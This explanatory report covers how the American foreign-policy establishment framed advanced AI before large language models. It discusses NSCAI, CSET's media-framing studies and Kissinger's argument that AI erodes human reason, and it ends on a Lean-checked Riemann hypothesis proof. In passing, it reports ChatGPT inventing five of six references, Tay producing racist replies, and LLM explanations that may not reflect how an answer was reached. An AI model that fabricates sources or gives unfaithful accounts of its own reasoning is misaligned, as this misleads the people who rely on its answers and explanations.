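# How the foreign-policy establishment framed advanced AI before large language models, and what it missed

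## The strategists, their institutions and the AI they knew

Between about 2015 and 2021, American strategists, former officials and defence analysts began to write about artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of war, diplomacy and national survival. Most of them came to the subject from other fields. They came to describe the danger in the same few ways in magazine essays, think-tank papers and, in March 2021, an official commission's final report to Congress and the President. Less than two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which introduced the public to a kind of AI that the strategists had paid little attention to.

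### Who they were

In this report, the foreign-policy establishment means the officials, former officials, think-tank analysts, commissions and journals that shape a country's foreign and defence policy. The people who matter for this subject are few and mostly American.

The most famous of these strategists was Henry Kissinger, national-security adviser and secretary of state to Presidents Nixon and Ford. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Kissinger (2018) recalled that three years earlier he had nearly skipped the conference session where he first heard about a program that played the board game Go. He admitted his "lack of technical competence" and organized informal talks with people who knew more.

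Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, became Henry Kissinger's regular co-author. FedScoop's *Alphabet, Microsoft leaders named to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* describes Schmidt as a technical adviser to the board of Google's parent company and the chair, since 2016, of the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher wrote *The Metamorphosis* (2019), also for *The Atlantic*, and then a book. Nye (2021), a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, reviewed the book and read it as a warning that AI will challenge the primacy of human reason.

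Robert Work had been deputy secretary of defense. According to Inside Defense's *Former Google CEO selected to lead National Security Commission on AI*, he directed the Pentagon's first high-profile AI project. The project, called Maven, used image-recognition software to pick out objects in drone footage.

Three other people appear repeatedly in the later sections. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, is best known for writing on the risk of war between the United States and China. He later wrote the essay *The Path to AI Arms Control* with Kissinger. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, worked on autonomous-weapons policy at the Pentagon before writing about the subject. Richard Danzig was secretary of the Navy under President Clinton.

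Their institutions overlap a good deal. Scharre and Danzig both published through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. LittleSis, a database of powerful people's affiliations, also lists Work there. Allison directed Harvard's Belfer Center for many years. RAND, the oldest of these bodies, has done research for the US military since the 1940s. The newest is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), founded in January 2019. Its first director, Jason Matheny, sat on the government's AI commission with Schmidt and Work, and became head of RAND in 2022.

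### Framings and securitization

A framing is a way of describing an issue that selects what the problem is, who causes it and what should be done. For example, an analyst who describes a program that writes false news stories as a foreign weapon will probably ask for better defences and perhaps retaliation. If the analyst instead describes the same program as one more thing that makes it harder for the public to tell what is true, they will ask for something else, maybe schooling or rules for media companies.

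Four framings dominate the establishment's writing on AI in these years:

- **Epistemic erosion:** AI weakens people's ability to reason, to explain events and to agree on facts.
- **Misuse:** hostile states, and sometimes criminals or terrorists, turn AI against open societies.
- **The race with China:** whoever leads in AI gains military and economic power over the other.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The strategists mostly had weapons and escalation in mind.

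Writers freely mixed different concerns about AI. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, Schmidt and Work go in a few paragraphs from disinformation that can "jar our sense of reality" to cyberattacks, armed commercial drones and a competition with China that they say America must win. They do not mention loss of control over AI.

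Securitization goes further than framing by presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes a process in which somebody with standing names a threat to something valued, usually the nation, and calls for measures outside ordinary politics. An audience then accepts or rejects the case. The paper stresses that successful securitization shows only that the portrayal persuaded people. The danger itself may be real, exaggerated or imaginary.

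### Learning from labels

The AI these writers knew was deep learning, which uses data to tune a neural network, a large array of adjustable numbers, until it gives useful answers. The standard example is an image classifier. People first label many pictures ("truck", "building"). The network takes in the pixels of one picture and produces a score for each possible label. An algorithm compares the scores with the human label, adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. The finished network can then label unlabelled pictures.

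An image-recognition system works best on pictures that resemble its training set. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the technical primer in the commission's report, notes that such systems need large amounts of labelled data, handle only narrow tasks, generalize poorly when conditions change, and are hard to interpret. CSET's analysts had much the same technology in mind. In *National Power After AI*, Daniels and Chang (2021) wrote that a military would have to structure, label and clean its data before it could use the technology, and they expected this to be a herculean job.

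### Learning by playing

Game-playing programs made the deeper impression, above all on Kissinger. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many experts had expected human professionals to stay ahead for another decade. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains the stages by which AlphaGo, built by Google's laboratory DeepMind, learned to beat them.

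The researchers began with ordinary learning from labels, using 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server to train a network to predict the human player's move. It was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. Next, the network played against earlier versions of itself. Each game was scored +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and the algorithm adjusted the network to make winning moves more likely. The resulting network beat the version trained only on human moves in more than 80% of games. The researchers then trained another network to predict the winner from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with a search through possible continuations, so that it spent its time on promising moves.

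AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, the leading player of the previous decade, 4–1 in Seoul (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*).

Kissinger's retelling leaves out the first stage of AlphaGo's training. In his essay, the machine gets the rules of Go and then teaches itself through endless practice. The AlphaGo of 2016 did not learn that way, but this is a fair description of its successor, AlphaZero, which started from random play with no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero in December 2017.

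Its single network looks at a position and gives two outputs: a probability for each move, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*. A search uses these to explore possible continuations and returns an improved set of move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then reduces the quantity

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

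The first term is small when the forecast matches the actual result. The second pulls the network's initial move choices towards those produced by the search. The third keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large. Each improvement in the network improves the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. Kissinger was struck that a machine could pass 1,500 years of human practice so quickly. The four-hour figure is a little misleading, though, because DeepMind ran 5,000 specialized chips to generate the games. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that the full training took about nine hours for chess and 13 days for Go.

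AlphaZero was general only in a limited sense. The same algorithm worked across games, but the researchers trained a separate network for each one, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. DeepMind's team conceded in 2018 that AI systems often failed on even slightly modified tasks.

### How a language model differs

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text on a very large body of writing, then adapted to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word of each passage is already the right answer. This first phase of training also doesn't need a score like the one a board game supplies. The same network can translate a letter, explain a contract or write a computer program, depending on what the user asks for. The leading systems of December 2026 are LLMs to which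 developers have added a lot of trial-and-error training that draws partly on AlphaZero. The commission's primer mentions early LLMs in a single sentence, describing systems whose text was almost indistinguishable from human prose.

This difference matters for alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is highly capable. In Go, developers can express what they intend as one number, +1 for a win, but no such number exists for "give honest and useful advice". A system that takes requests on any subject will also meet situations its developers never considered.

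### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Kissinger ended his 2018 essay by suggesting a presidential commission of "eminent thinkers" to help develop a national vision for AI and relate it to humanistic traditions. Two months later Congress gave a more practical job to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which it created in section 1051 of the annual defence bill. Trump (2018) signed the bill on 13 August.

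Congress asked NSCAI how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defence needs. The commission's *Final Report* lists the subjects it was to examine: competitiveness, technological advantage, international trends, research investment, the workforce, data standards, the future evolution of AI, the risks of military use and ethical concerns. But the mandate assumed that the country needed more AI, sooner, and Congress did not ask the commission to examine that assumption.

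NSCAI had 15 members. According to HSToday, Congress appointed 12, the secretary of defense two and the secretary of commerce one. Schmidt was chair and Work vice chair. Several others ran businesses that were building or selling AI. Digital Watch's *Members appointed to the US National Security Commission for Artificial Intelligence* names Safra Catz, co-chief executive of Oracle; Eric Horvitz, director of Microsoft Research; and Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon Web Services. Andrew Moore, the head of Google's cloud AI business, also had a seat, but nobody from OpenAI did. NSCAI's own list also includes Matheny, Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the investor Gilman Louie and Katharina McFarland, a former Pentagon acquisition chief.

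The trade press noticed the tilt at once. C4ISRNET, a defence-technology outlet, titled its story *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security*. The article described Google as in effect represented twice, through Schmidt and Moore, even though the company had just declined to renew its Project Maven contract after staff protests. It was sensible to want industry knowledge on the commission, but this also meant that companies with a commercial stake in government AI spending helped write the advice on how much to spend.

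The commission started work in the spring of 2019. NSCAI's slides on its mandate, *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), show a final report due in October 2020, but the commission issued a second interim report that month and the final report in March 2021. The commissioners held five public plenary sessions, totaling about 15 hours, and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. Bajraktari, in *Letter from the Executive Director*, says they found near-consensus among their partners on the power of AI, the urgency of investing more and the duty to follow democratic principles. That is probably true of the people they met, many of whom worked in government or the AI industry.

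The result had 16 chapters, with draft legislation attached. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) presented it to two House subcommittees on 12 March in their *Joint Written Testimony*.

### From the open letter to ChatGPT

- **July 2015.** At a conference in Buenos Aires, AI researchers call for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warns of a global AI arms race. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counts over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) notes that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, is one of them.
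- **March 2016.** AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol. By Google's account, tens of millions of people in China watch live.
- **October 2016.** The NSTC, a White House science council, publishes a survey of AI and its policy questions, with a plan for federal research.
- **December 2017.** DeepMind introduces AlphaZero.
- **June 2018.** Kissinger's essay appears in *The Atlantic*.
- **August 2018.** The NSCAI becomes law. CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018) reads the act as a sign of concern about ethics, public-private partnerships and competition with China.
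- **July and November 2019.** The commission issues its initial report and its first interim report.
- **March 2021.** The commission issues its final report.
- **30 November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT. The HISTORY.com Editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, record that it soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history.

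## How often each framing appeared in print

Georgetown's CSET twice tried to measure how the press described AI in the decade before ChatGPT. Its analysts worried that talk of an AI "arms race" could lead great powers to neglect safety and make them less willing to cooperate. Their figures cover the race framing and one version of loss of control, the fear of autonomous weapons, but not the establishment's other two framings, epistemic erosion and misuse by hostile states.

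### From three outlets to 325

In *Mainframes* (2020), CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the journal *Foreign Affairs*, and Defense One, which publishes defence news and opinion. It looked for descriptions of AI as a race between two or more governments or companies. The terms "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" all counted.

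CSET also recorded why each article used the idea: to argue for a change (motivation), to describe the world (explanation) or to attack the idea (critique). Explanation was the most common purpose. Motivation and critique grew over time and were more common in Defense One than in Reuters. The Americans CSET most often linked with motivation came from the tech sector, the Senate and the Pentagon.

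The second study was far larger. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, took 7.9 million articles that 325 US sources had published between 2012 and 2020, using the news database LexisNexis. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. The team then ran keyword queries for four framings:

- **Competition:** AI development is a race between governments, companies or other actors.
- **Killer Robots:** armies will field lethal autonomous weapons.
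- **World Without Work:** AI will replace human labour.
- **Economic Gold Rush:** AI will raise productivity and create enormous wealth.

For Competition, a mention of AI had to fall within 20 characters, or three or four words, of a term such as "arms race", "rivalry", "battle", "superiority" or "strategic advantage". The query would find "AI arms race" but could miss a paragraph that described one at length. The rule for Killer Robots, as CSET describes it, was mostly looser. An article qualified if it mentioned AI and contained a phrase such as "autonomous weapons", "laws of war" or "human control".

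Competition still came out well ahead:

| Framing | Articles, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles, 2012–2020 | Articles in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.4% | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 0.5% | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 0.5% | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 0.4% | 96 | 0.2% |

In 2020, the Competition framing appeared about as often as the other three combined (728 against 734), but in just over 1% of that year's AI articles. Over the whole period, 3,207 articles, or 2.6%, matched at least one of the four queries. (The totals in the table add up to more because some articles matched more than one.) Much of the rest was financial reporting, product advertising, or stories about something else that mentioned AI in passing.

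The queries also missed some relevant articles. Imbrie and colleagues checked a sample of 250 unmatched articles and found "only six" that the queries should arguably have caught. If that 2.4% rate held across the roughly 122,000 AI articles that had not matched, the queries missed about 2,900, nearly as many as they found. A sample of 250 is too small to settle the number, but CSET may have caught only about half of the articles that used one of its framings. The ranking of the four framings would hold if the misses fell evenly across them, which nobody has checked.

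### The peak in 2015

Shares are a safer guide to change over time than raw counts, because the number of AI articles grew so fast. If 728 articles made up 1.3% of the 2020 total, that total was about 56,000, or about 45% of all the AI articles from the nine years. Some of the growth may come from changes in what LexisNexis carried. The team didn't adjust for those changes, but says its main conclusions don't depend on outlets that appear only in 2020.

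Killer Robots reached its highest share in 2015, when it was almost as common as Competition. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four. Imbrie and colleagues connect the 2015 peak with publicity work by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The AI researchers' open letter on autonomous weapons also came out that July. The share rose by a smaller amount in 2017, perhaps because of *Slaughterbots*, a short film that went viral after its debut at a UN weapons meeting.

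World Without Work and Competition also peaked in 2015. Competition then declined for a while before levelling out, and Economic Gold Rush peaked in 2018. Competition therefore had its largest share of AI coverage before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and three years before Congress created NSCAI. Neither event can have started this framing, although both may have helped sustain it.

CSET's team compares its two studies and suggests, more boldly, that a hardening of foreign-policy talk between 2012 and 2015 may have encouraged general audiences to see AI as a contest. The race framing's share fell after 2015 in the first study, as coverage became more varied, but held up in the second, which included many general outlets.

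If that is right, the establishment shaped how everybody else framed AI, but the evidence is weak. The first study covered only three outlets, and one of them, Reuters, has a general audience. Neither study traces the idea from a specialist article into a general one, and journalists at both kinds of outlet could have been reacting to the same speeches and events.

### What counted as competition

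Many of the 1,702 Competition articles were about business rather than the United States and China. Companies made up 56% of the organizations that these articles mentioned, against 17% for US government bodies, and Google was mentioned most often. The rule for Competition covers a vendor's promise of "AI for strategic advantage" as well as a general's worries about China.

The mix of sources makes this problem worse. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, supplied 28% of all the AI articles, more than any other source. PRWeb and Business Wire, which do the same, supplied another 15%. The three services account for 509 of the Competition articles (30%) and 45% of the Economic Gold Rush articles, but less than 8% of the Killer Robots articles. Press releases are good evidence of how companies want to sell AI, but much weaker evidence of how journalists see it. *Disappointment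 or hype*, a study of three US dailies, found a more positive tone where only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools.

Without the three press-release services, Competition still leads, with 1,193 articles to 610 for World Without Work. The lead is smaller in ordinary news outlets. CSET's breakdown by source includes eleven that serve general or political readers: *The New York Times*, CNN, CNN International, Fox News, *Politico*, *CQ Roll Call*, *U.S. News & World Report*, *The Boston Globe*, *Wired*, *The Christian Science Monitor* and *Slate*. Together they ran 401 articles with the Competition framing, 287 with Killer Robots, 275 with World Without Work and 58 with Economic Gold Rush. In *The New York Times*, Killer Robots appeared more often than Competition, in 121 articles to 105. This fits poorly with the idea that the general press converged on the race framing, although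 a late shift might not show in these nine-year totals.

LexisNexis did not carry *The Wall Street Journal* or *The Washington Post*, which people in Washington read closely. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an earlier analysis, by Chuan, Tsai and Cho, of 399 articles from those two papers and *The New York Times*. Chuan, Tsai and Cho used different categories and found that a different framing, productivity and profit, was the most common. A ranking of framings depends a good deal on which ones the researchers look for.

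Keyword queries also don't distinguish articles that endorse a framing from those that criticize it. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, the title of a 2019 *Foreign Policy* article that CSET itself cites, satisfies the Competition rule. The first study's labels for purpose dealt with this problem, but unfortunately the larger study has no similar labels.

In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) compared human coding with automated analysis of AI coverage in four countries. Their software differed from CSET's queries, but its weaknesses are relevant here. It identified topics fairly reliably but did worse on framings, mainly because it missed the positions people took. It also exaggerated the role of politicians, since an article can name someone without reporting what they said. CSET's lists of names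 have the same limitation. Competition articles mentioned Donald Trump more often than anyone else, but this does not show that he was the one describing AI as a race.

### No category for alignment

CSET's list of search terms for Killer Robots included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". Campaigners used such language about autonomous weapons, while safety researchers used it about alignment failures. CSET's query counted both uses as being about weapons. It did not count articles about alignment that used none of the listed terms.

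These figures therefore cannot show how often alignment appeared in the press between 2012 and 2020. Alignment was also absent from the four further framings that Imbrie and colleagues said deserved study: surveillance, the faster pace of war, biased systems, and brittle systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

The confusion also appears outside CSET's work. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to sort the vocabulary of 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 into topics, without choosing the topics beforehand. One topic, which they named "X-risk Campaigns", has both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons" among its five closest terms, which suggests that newspapers wrote about the two in similar language. On Twitter, the same method produced two separate topics, one close to "singularity" and "wipe out", the other to "Putin" and "Pentagon".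 In the newspapers, it also separated "China Rising" from "Competitive Advantage", a mostly commercial topic, while CSET's Competition query had combined the two.

### Counts since ChatGPT

Researchers have counted AI coverage again since 2022, with other methods and categories, so their percentages do not continue CSET's series.

The newer studies seem to differ on how prominent the race framing was. FU Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026) summarizes Bárbara Mota's study of 6,829 articles published in twelve major newspapers between 2010 and 2024. Rivalry between China and the United States was one of the main storylines, and coverage of AI and politics more than sextupled in the two years after ChatGPT's release. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to identify the moral of each of 8,924 AI articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East.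 North American stories leaned towards caution and gave less weight to competitiveness than the others did.

Both can be true, because a reporter can describe a race without telling readers that their country must win it. In CSET's first study, describing the race counts as explanation and telling readers that their country must win it counts as motivation.

Piper and Pearman also compared AI stories with other news, which CSET had not done. North American outlets were negative in about 33% of their AI articles and 41% of their other articles. After the researchers adjusted for this negative tone, the gap between North America and the other regions in how often AI stories had a cautionary moral shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. The number of alarming AI stories may therefore reflect the general tone of American journalism more than its view of AI.

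These studies all cover the press, but others examine what officials and companies say. *Looking through a policy window* analyses 63 federal AI policy documents from 2016 to 2020 and finds minimal attention to events or indicators that highlight social and ethical concerns. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words by politicians, civil servants, companies, campaigners and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. Industry used the race metaphor most consistently, often to describe commercial competition.

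Two other studies give figures for the framings that CSET left out. Both used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to summarize the harms in news articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and sort them into categories. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that 7.2% of the 16,312 articles reporting a harm fell under existential risk, a category that explicitly includes misalignment. The share was 6.7% among those from North America. Globally, existential-risk articles made up about 2.8% of all 42,853 AI articles in the collection.

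CSET's Killer Robots query, with weapons included, had matched only 0.2% of AI articles in 2020. The language model's figure is fourteen times higher, but the two aren't directly comparable because a language model can recognize an idea without the exact phrase. The model's sorting was also rough. It scored 0.60 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and the existential category includes wars that might follow from losing control of AI.

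*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined news coverage from six countries, excluding sites that distribute press releases. Among US articles that reported a harm, 31% dealt with malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, making it the second most common concern after economic and environmental damage. Another 20% fell under safety, failures and limitations, a broad category that covers both chatbots with weak guardrails and the end of humanity, and 19.5% dealt with misinformation. The least common concern, at 9.3% across the six countries, was over-reliance on AI and the loss of human agency, the category closest to Henry Kissinger's fear for human reason.

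## Kissinger's argument that AI would erode human reason

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in June 2018, Henry Kissinger warned that people would come to live by conclusions nobody could explain and would lose the habit of working things out for themselves. He kept reworking the argument with technologists until his death in 2023. It was the least military of the establishment's framings of AI.

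### From the printing press to AlphaZero

Kissinger starts with the printing press, which he considers the invention that has most changed modern history so far. It let the search for empirical knowledge displace religious doctrine, and over time reason replaced faith as the accepted way of explaining the world. He believes the present world order grew out of that change.

In Kissinger's view, the internet had already begun to erode human reason. He says people look up facts but rarely ask what they mean. Search engines tailor results to each user's preferences, so that "truth becomes relative". Social media leaves its users no solitude in which to form convictions, and it exposes politicians to so many narrow grievances that they have no time to think. He offers no evidence for these claims, which read more like a complaint about modern life than a step in an argument. But they do supply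 a mechanism, which is that people stop reflecting when something quicker is available. He expects AI to make this much worse.

One of the three dangers Kissinger then describes is that AI may produce unintended results because it lacks the context to interpret instructions. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was meant to make friendly conversation in the style of a 19-year-old girl but produced racist and sexist replies.

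Kissinger also argues that AI may change how people think, even when it does what they asked. AlphaGo beat the best Go players with moves that no human had conceived. He says people had played Go partly to learn strategies they could use elsewhere in life, but the program plays only to win, and its success changes the game's purpose.

Finally, Kissinger warns that AI may reach the right answer without being able to explain why it is right. His main example is AlphaZero, which played chess in a style nobody had seen before. He asks what will become of human consciousness if AI surpasses people's ability to explain the world, and societies can no longer interpret it in terms meaningful to them.

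As an argument, the essay runs roughly like this:

1. Since the Enlightenment, societies have relied on reasons that people can follow and check.
2. AI will reach better conclusions than people do, by processes that people cannot follow.
3. People will accept those conclusions anyway, or try to imitate the machine.
4. People lose abilities that they stop using.
5. Societies will therefore lose the ability to explain their world.

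Besides the presidential commission, he wants developers to ask themselves his questions while they build.

### Testing the reasoning

Kissinger's opening premise is too strong. Most people have never followed the reasons behind most of what they rely on; patients take antibiotics without reading the trials. The Enlightenment offered only the assurance that somebody could check those reasons, and that the patient could in principle learn to do so. AI breaks with the past only where experts cannot follow its reasoning either.

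Kissinger also contradicts himself about goals. He writes that automation pursues goals that people have set, while AI "establishes its own objectives". Later he writes that AI "knows only one purpose: to win". These can't both be true of AlphaGo. DeepMind's researchers chose the goal when they rewarded the program for winning, so AlphaGo counts as automation by Kissinger's definition, even though it found new ways to win.

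It would have been reasonable for Kissinger to claim that an AI system picks intermediate aims on the way to the goal that people gave it, which is close to what alignment researchers worry about, but he did not write that. His mistake does not undermine his main argument, because a tool can make its users lazy even when people set its goal.

Tay is a poor example for a different reason. Kissinger treats it as a machine that failed to understand the words "friendly" and "reasonable". He doesn't explain how Tay learned to talk, so a reader can't tell whether the fault lay in the instructions, the program or what people said to it.

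AlphaGo may even support the opposite conclusion. Kissinger asks whether people could learn its moves now that "a new master" had demonstrated them, and leaves the question open. If they can, people have learned from the machine and human skill has grown. A year later, in *The Metamorphosis*, Kissinger and colleagues reported that chess experts were studying AlphaZero's moves, hoping to use them in their own play.

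Treating AlphaZero as the model of future AI did more damage. AlphaZero learned without any human games and outputs only moves, so it was natural to picture its successors as experts that could not explain themselves. Kissinger imagines asking a driverless car why it chose to hit one person rather than another. He thinks an honest car would reply that it didn't know, or that the questioner would not understand.

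Kissinger feared a machine that could not explain itself, but LLMs learn from human writing and answer in words, so they can always give a user a fluent explanation. That explanation is more generated text, however, and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Given his concerns, this may be worse than no explanation, since people who get none at least know they are taking the answer on trust.

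In one paragraph of his 2018 essay, Kissinger anticipated devices that would answer questions about the nature of reality or the meaning of life, and he asked whether children should learn values from "untethered algorithms". He gave the subject much less space than he gave to board games.

### How the argument changed

*The Metamorphosis*, Kissinger's 2019 essay with Schmidt and Huttenlocher, drops the earlier essay's claim that AI sets its own objectives. The three now write that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals", without mentioning the reversal. They see the danger in people handing their judgment to machines, which is a better argument because it doesn't depend on AI having goals of its own.

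Kissinger and his two co-authors compare AI to the oracle at Delphi, which left people to interpret its cryptic messages. They also note that some driverless cars inch forward at traffic lights, as impatient human drivers do, though nobody gave them a rule to do so, and ask what else such systems have learned without anyone knowing.

Their remedies are more concrete than in 2018. They suggest programming digital assistants to refuse philosophical questions, keeping people involved in high-stakes work such as reading X-rays, auditing AI systems, and founding a field of AI ethics. The X-ray proposal addresses the erosion of skill most directly, because doctors who must still read the images keep practising. But they also call the revolution "unstoppable" and say that trying to halt it would hand the future to people with more courage. They give no argument for this claim, which rules out halting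 AI, the most obvious response to a technology that might damage human reason.

*The Age of AI* followed in 2021. The same three authors summarized its argument in a Wall Street Journal essay, *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*. They add two examples to AlphaZero: halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found by using AI to model millions of compounds, and GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI. In their view, AI can perceive parts of reality that people cannot, and this ends the primacy of human reason. They recommend a middle course between deferring to AI and resisting it.

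Joseph Nye read the book as a warning. The reviewer in *Issues in Science and Technology* ("Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope") read it as closer to advocacy, and pointed out that Kissinger's 2018 warning about faster and bigger mistakes had disappeared. The review quotes the book's claim that where AI does a task better than a person, failing to use it may come to look "perverse or even negligent". That claim is hard to reconcile with a middle course. If it is negligent to overrule the better performer, people will defer to the machine whenever its record is better, which is what Kissinger had feared three years before.

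ChatGPT gave the three authors the example they had lacked. In February 2023 they published *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* in The Wall Street Journal, the clearest statement of the whole argument. They write that Enlightenment knowledge advanced in steps that people could test and teach, while generative AI gives people the result without the steps. This opens a gap between what people know and what they understand. They expect a chatbot's confident prose to make the gap harder to notice and to strengthen automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much.

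They also tested ChatGPT by asking it for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. It produced a convincing list, but only one title was real, with the wrong date, and the rest were invented. They were less careful earlier in the essay, where they relied on ChatGPT's "own words" for the claim that it makes probabilistic judgments about future outcomes. When they then questioned it directly, it replied that it could give probabilistic judgments but could not forecast future events. If ChatGPT can invent references, its account of itself is poor evidence of how it works.

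The same essay finally states the claim that people lose abilities they stop using. It says that critical thinking and writing "may atrophy", but offers no measurements. To test this, an experimenter would have to take the chatbot away and compare how its users then reason with how similar people who never had it do. Showing that people work faster, or write worse essays, with a chatbot at hand would not be enough. Any drop would also need to last, and it would have to involve more than one narrow skill, since people who stop doing long division lose that skill without obviously becoming worse at thinking.

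Gizmodo mocked the essay, partly because ChatGPT couldn't do elementary arithmetic. Less than four years later, an LLM helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, finished *Genesis* after Kissinger's death. The book goes well beyond his earlier argument about human reason. It advises preparing for a time when people are no longer "the only or even the principal actors on our planet" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). It discusses joining human brains to computers and redesigning human genes, but favors making machines more like people instead. It would also prefer that no machine smarter than humanity emerge unless developers have aligned it with human values. The 2018 essay had not stated that condition.

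Kissinger's older fear that AI would erode human reason remains in *Genesis*, which warns that AI could bring back a "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", a phrase quoted in Publishers Weekly's short, unimpressed review. *Book review*, a LessWrong critique, says the book is vague about risk and describes AI as it was around 2022. The reviewer still thought *Genesis* somewhat important, because leaders who respected Kissinger might take the dangers more seriously.

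### Has the Enlightenment ended?

The philosopher Yuk Hui accepted much of Kissinger's description but rejected his conclusion. Hui (2019) argues in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* that AI continues the Enlightenment. In his account, modern technology spread the Enlightenment's claim that reason is universal around the world more effectively than any book, and machines that analyse and infer continue the same project in another form.

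Hui also thinks Kissinger left out the politics. European ships and weapons spread European ideas, and other societies came to measure their own histories against European modernity. Now some of those societies, above all China, are overtaking the West. Hui notes that Kissinger wrote his undergraduate thesis partly on Oswald Spengler, the German theorist of the West's decline, who had complained that the "white" peoples gave their technical knowledge away. Read this way, *How the Enlightenment Ends* is partly about the end of Western dominance. Hui finds it odd that an essay lamenting the decline of human reason ends by asking the United States to make AI a national priority.

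Hui's alternative is technodiversity, his term for the idea that different cultures could develop technology from different ideas about people and nature. He notes that velocity has a direction as well as a speed, so acceleration can mean turning as well as going faster. The idea is attractive, but he doesn't describe what a machine-learning system built on other ideas would look like, and he admits that most of the thinking remains to be done.

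His reply is stronger as history than Kissinger's essay, but it is less effective at answering Kissinger's fear that AI would erode human reason, because people who use AI may stop reasoning even if AI is a product of reason.

The Issues in Science and Technology review addresses that point through Immanuel Kant. *The Age of AI* cites Kant on the limits of human knowledge and suggests that he prepares readers for machines that perceive more than people can. The reviewer answers with another of Kant's texts, in which the motto of enlightenment is to have the courage to use one's own understanding instead of deferring to guardians. By that standard, a society could have excellent science, all of it produced by machines, and no enlightenment. Hui and Kissinger are therefore talking partly about different things, since a computer can carry on reason as a method but not as a personal habit.

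### A proof that people checked before they understood it

In November 2026, mathematics supplied a much better test of Kissinger's fear than Go had. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the problem, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself has no finite value. The function encodes the prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the points where it equals zero, apart from a well-understood "trivial" set, have real part 1/2. If so, mathematicians have the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

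On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He published it without a paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

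Lean's users certified the proof as correct the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that his code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
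- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them carry a mathematical guarantee, which takes set theory for granted, that no false proof can get through.

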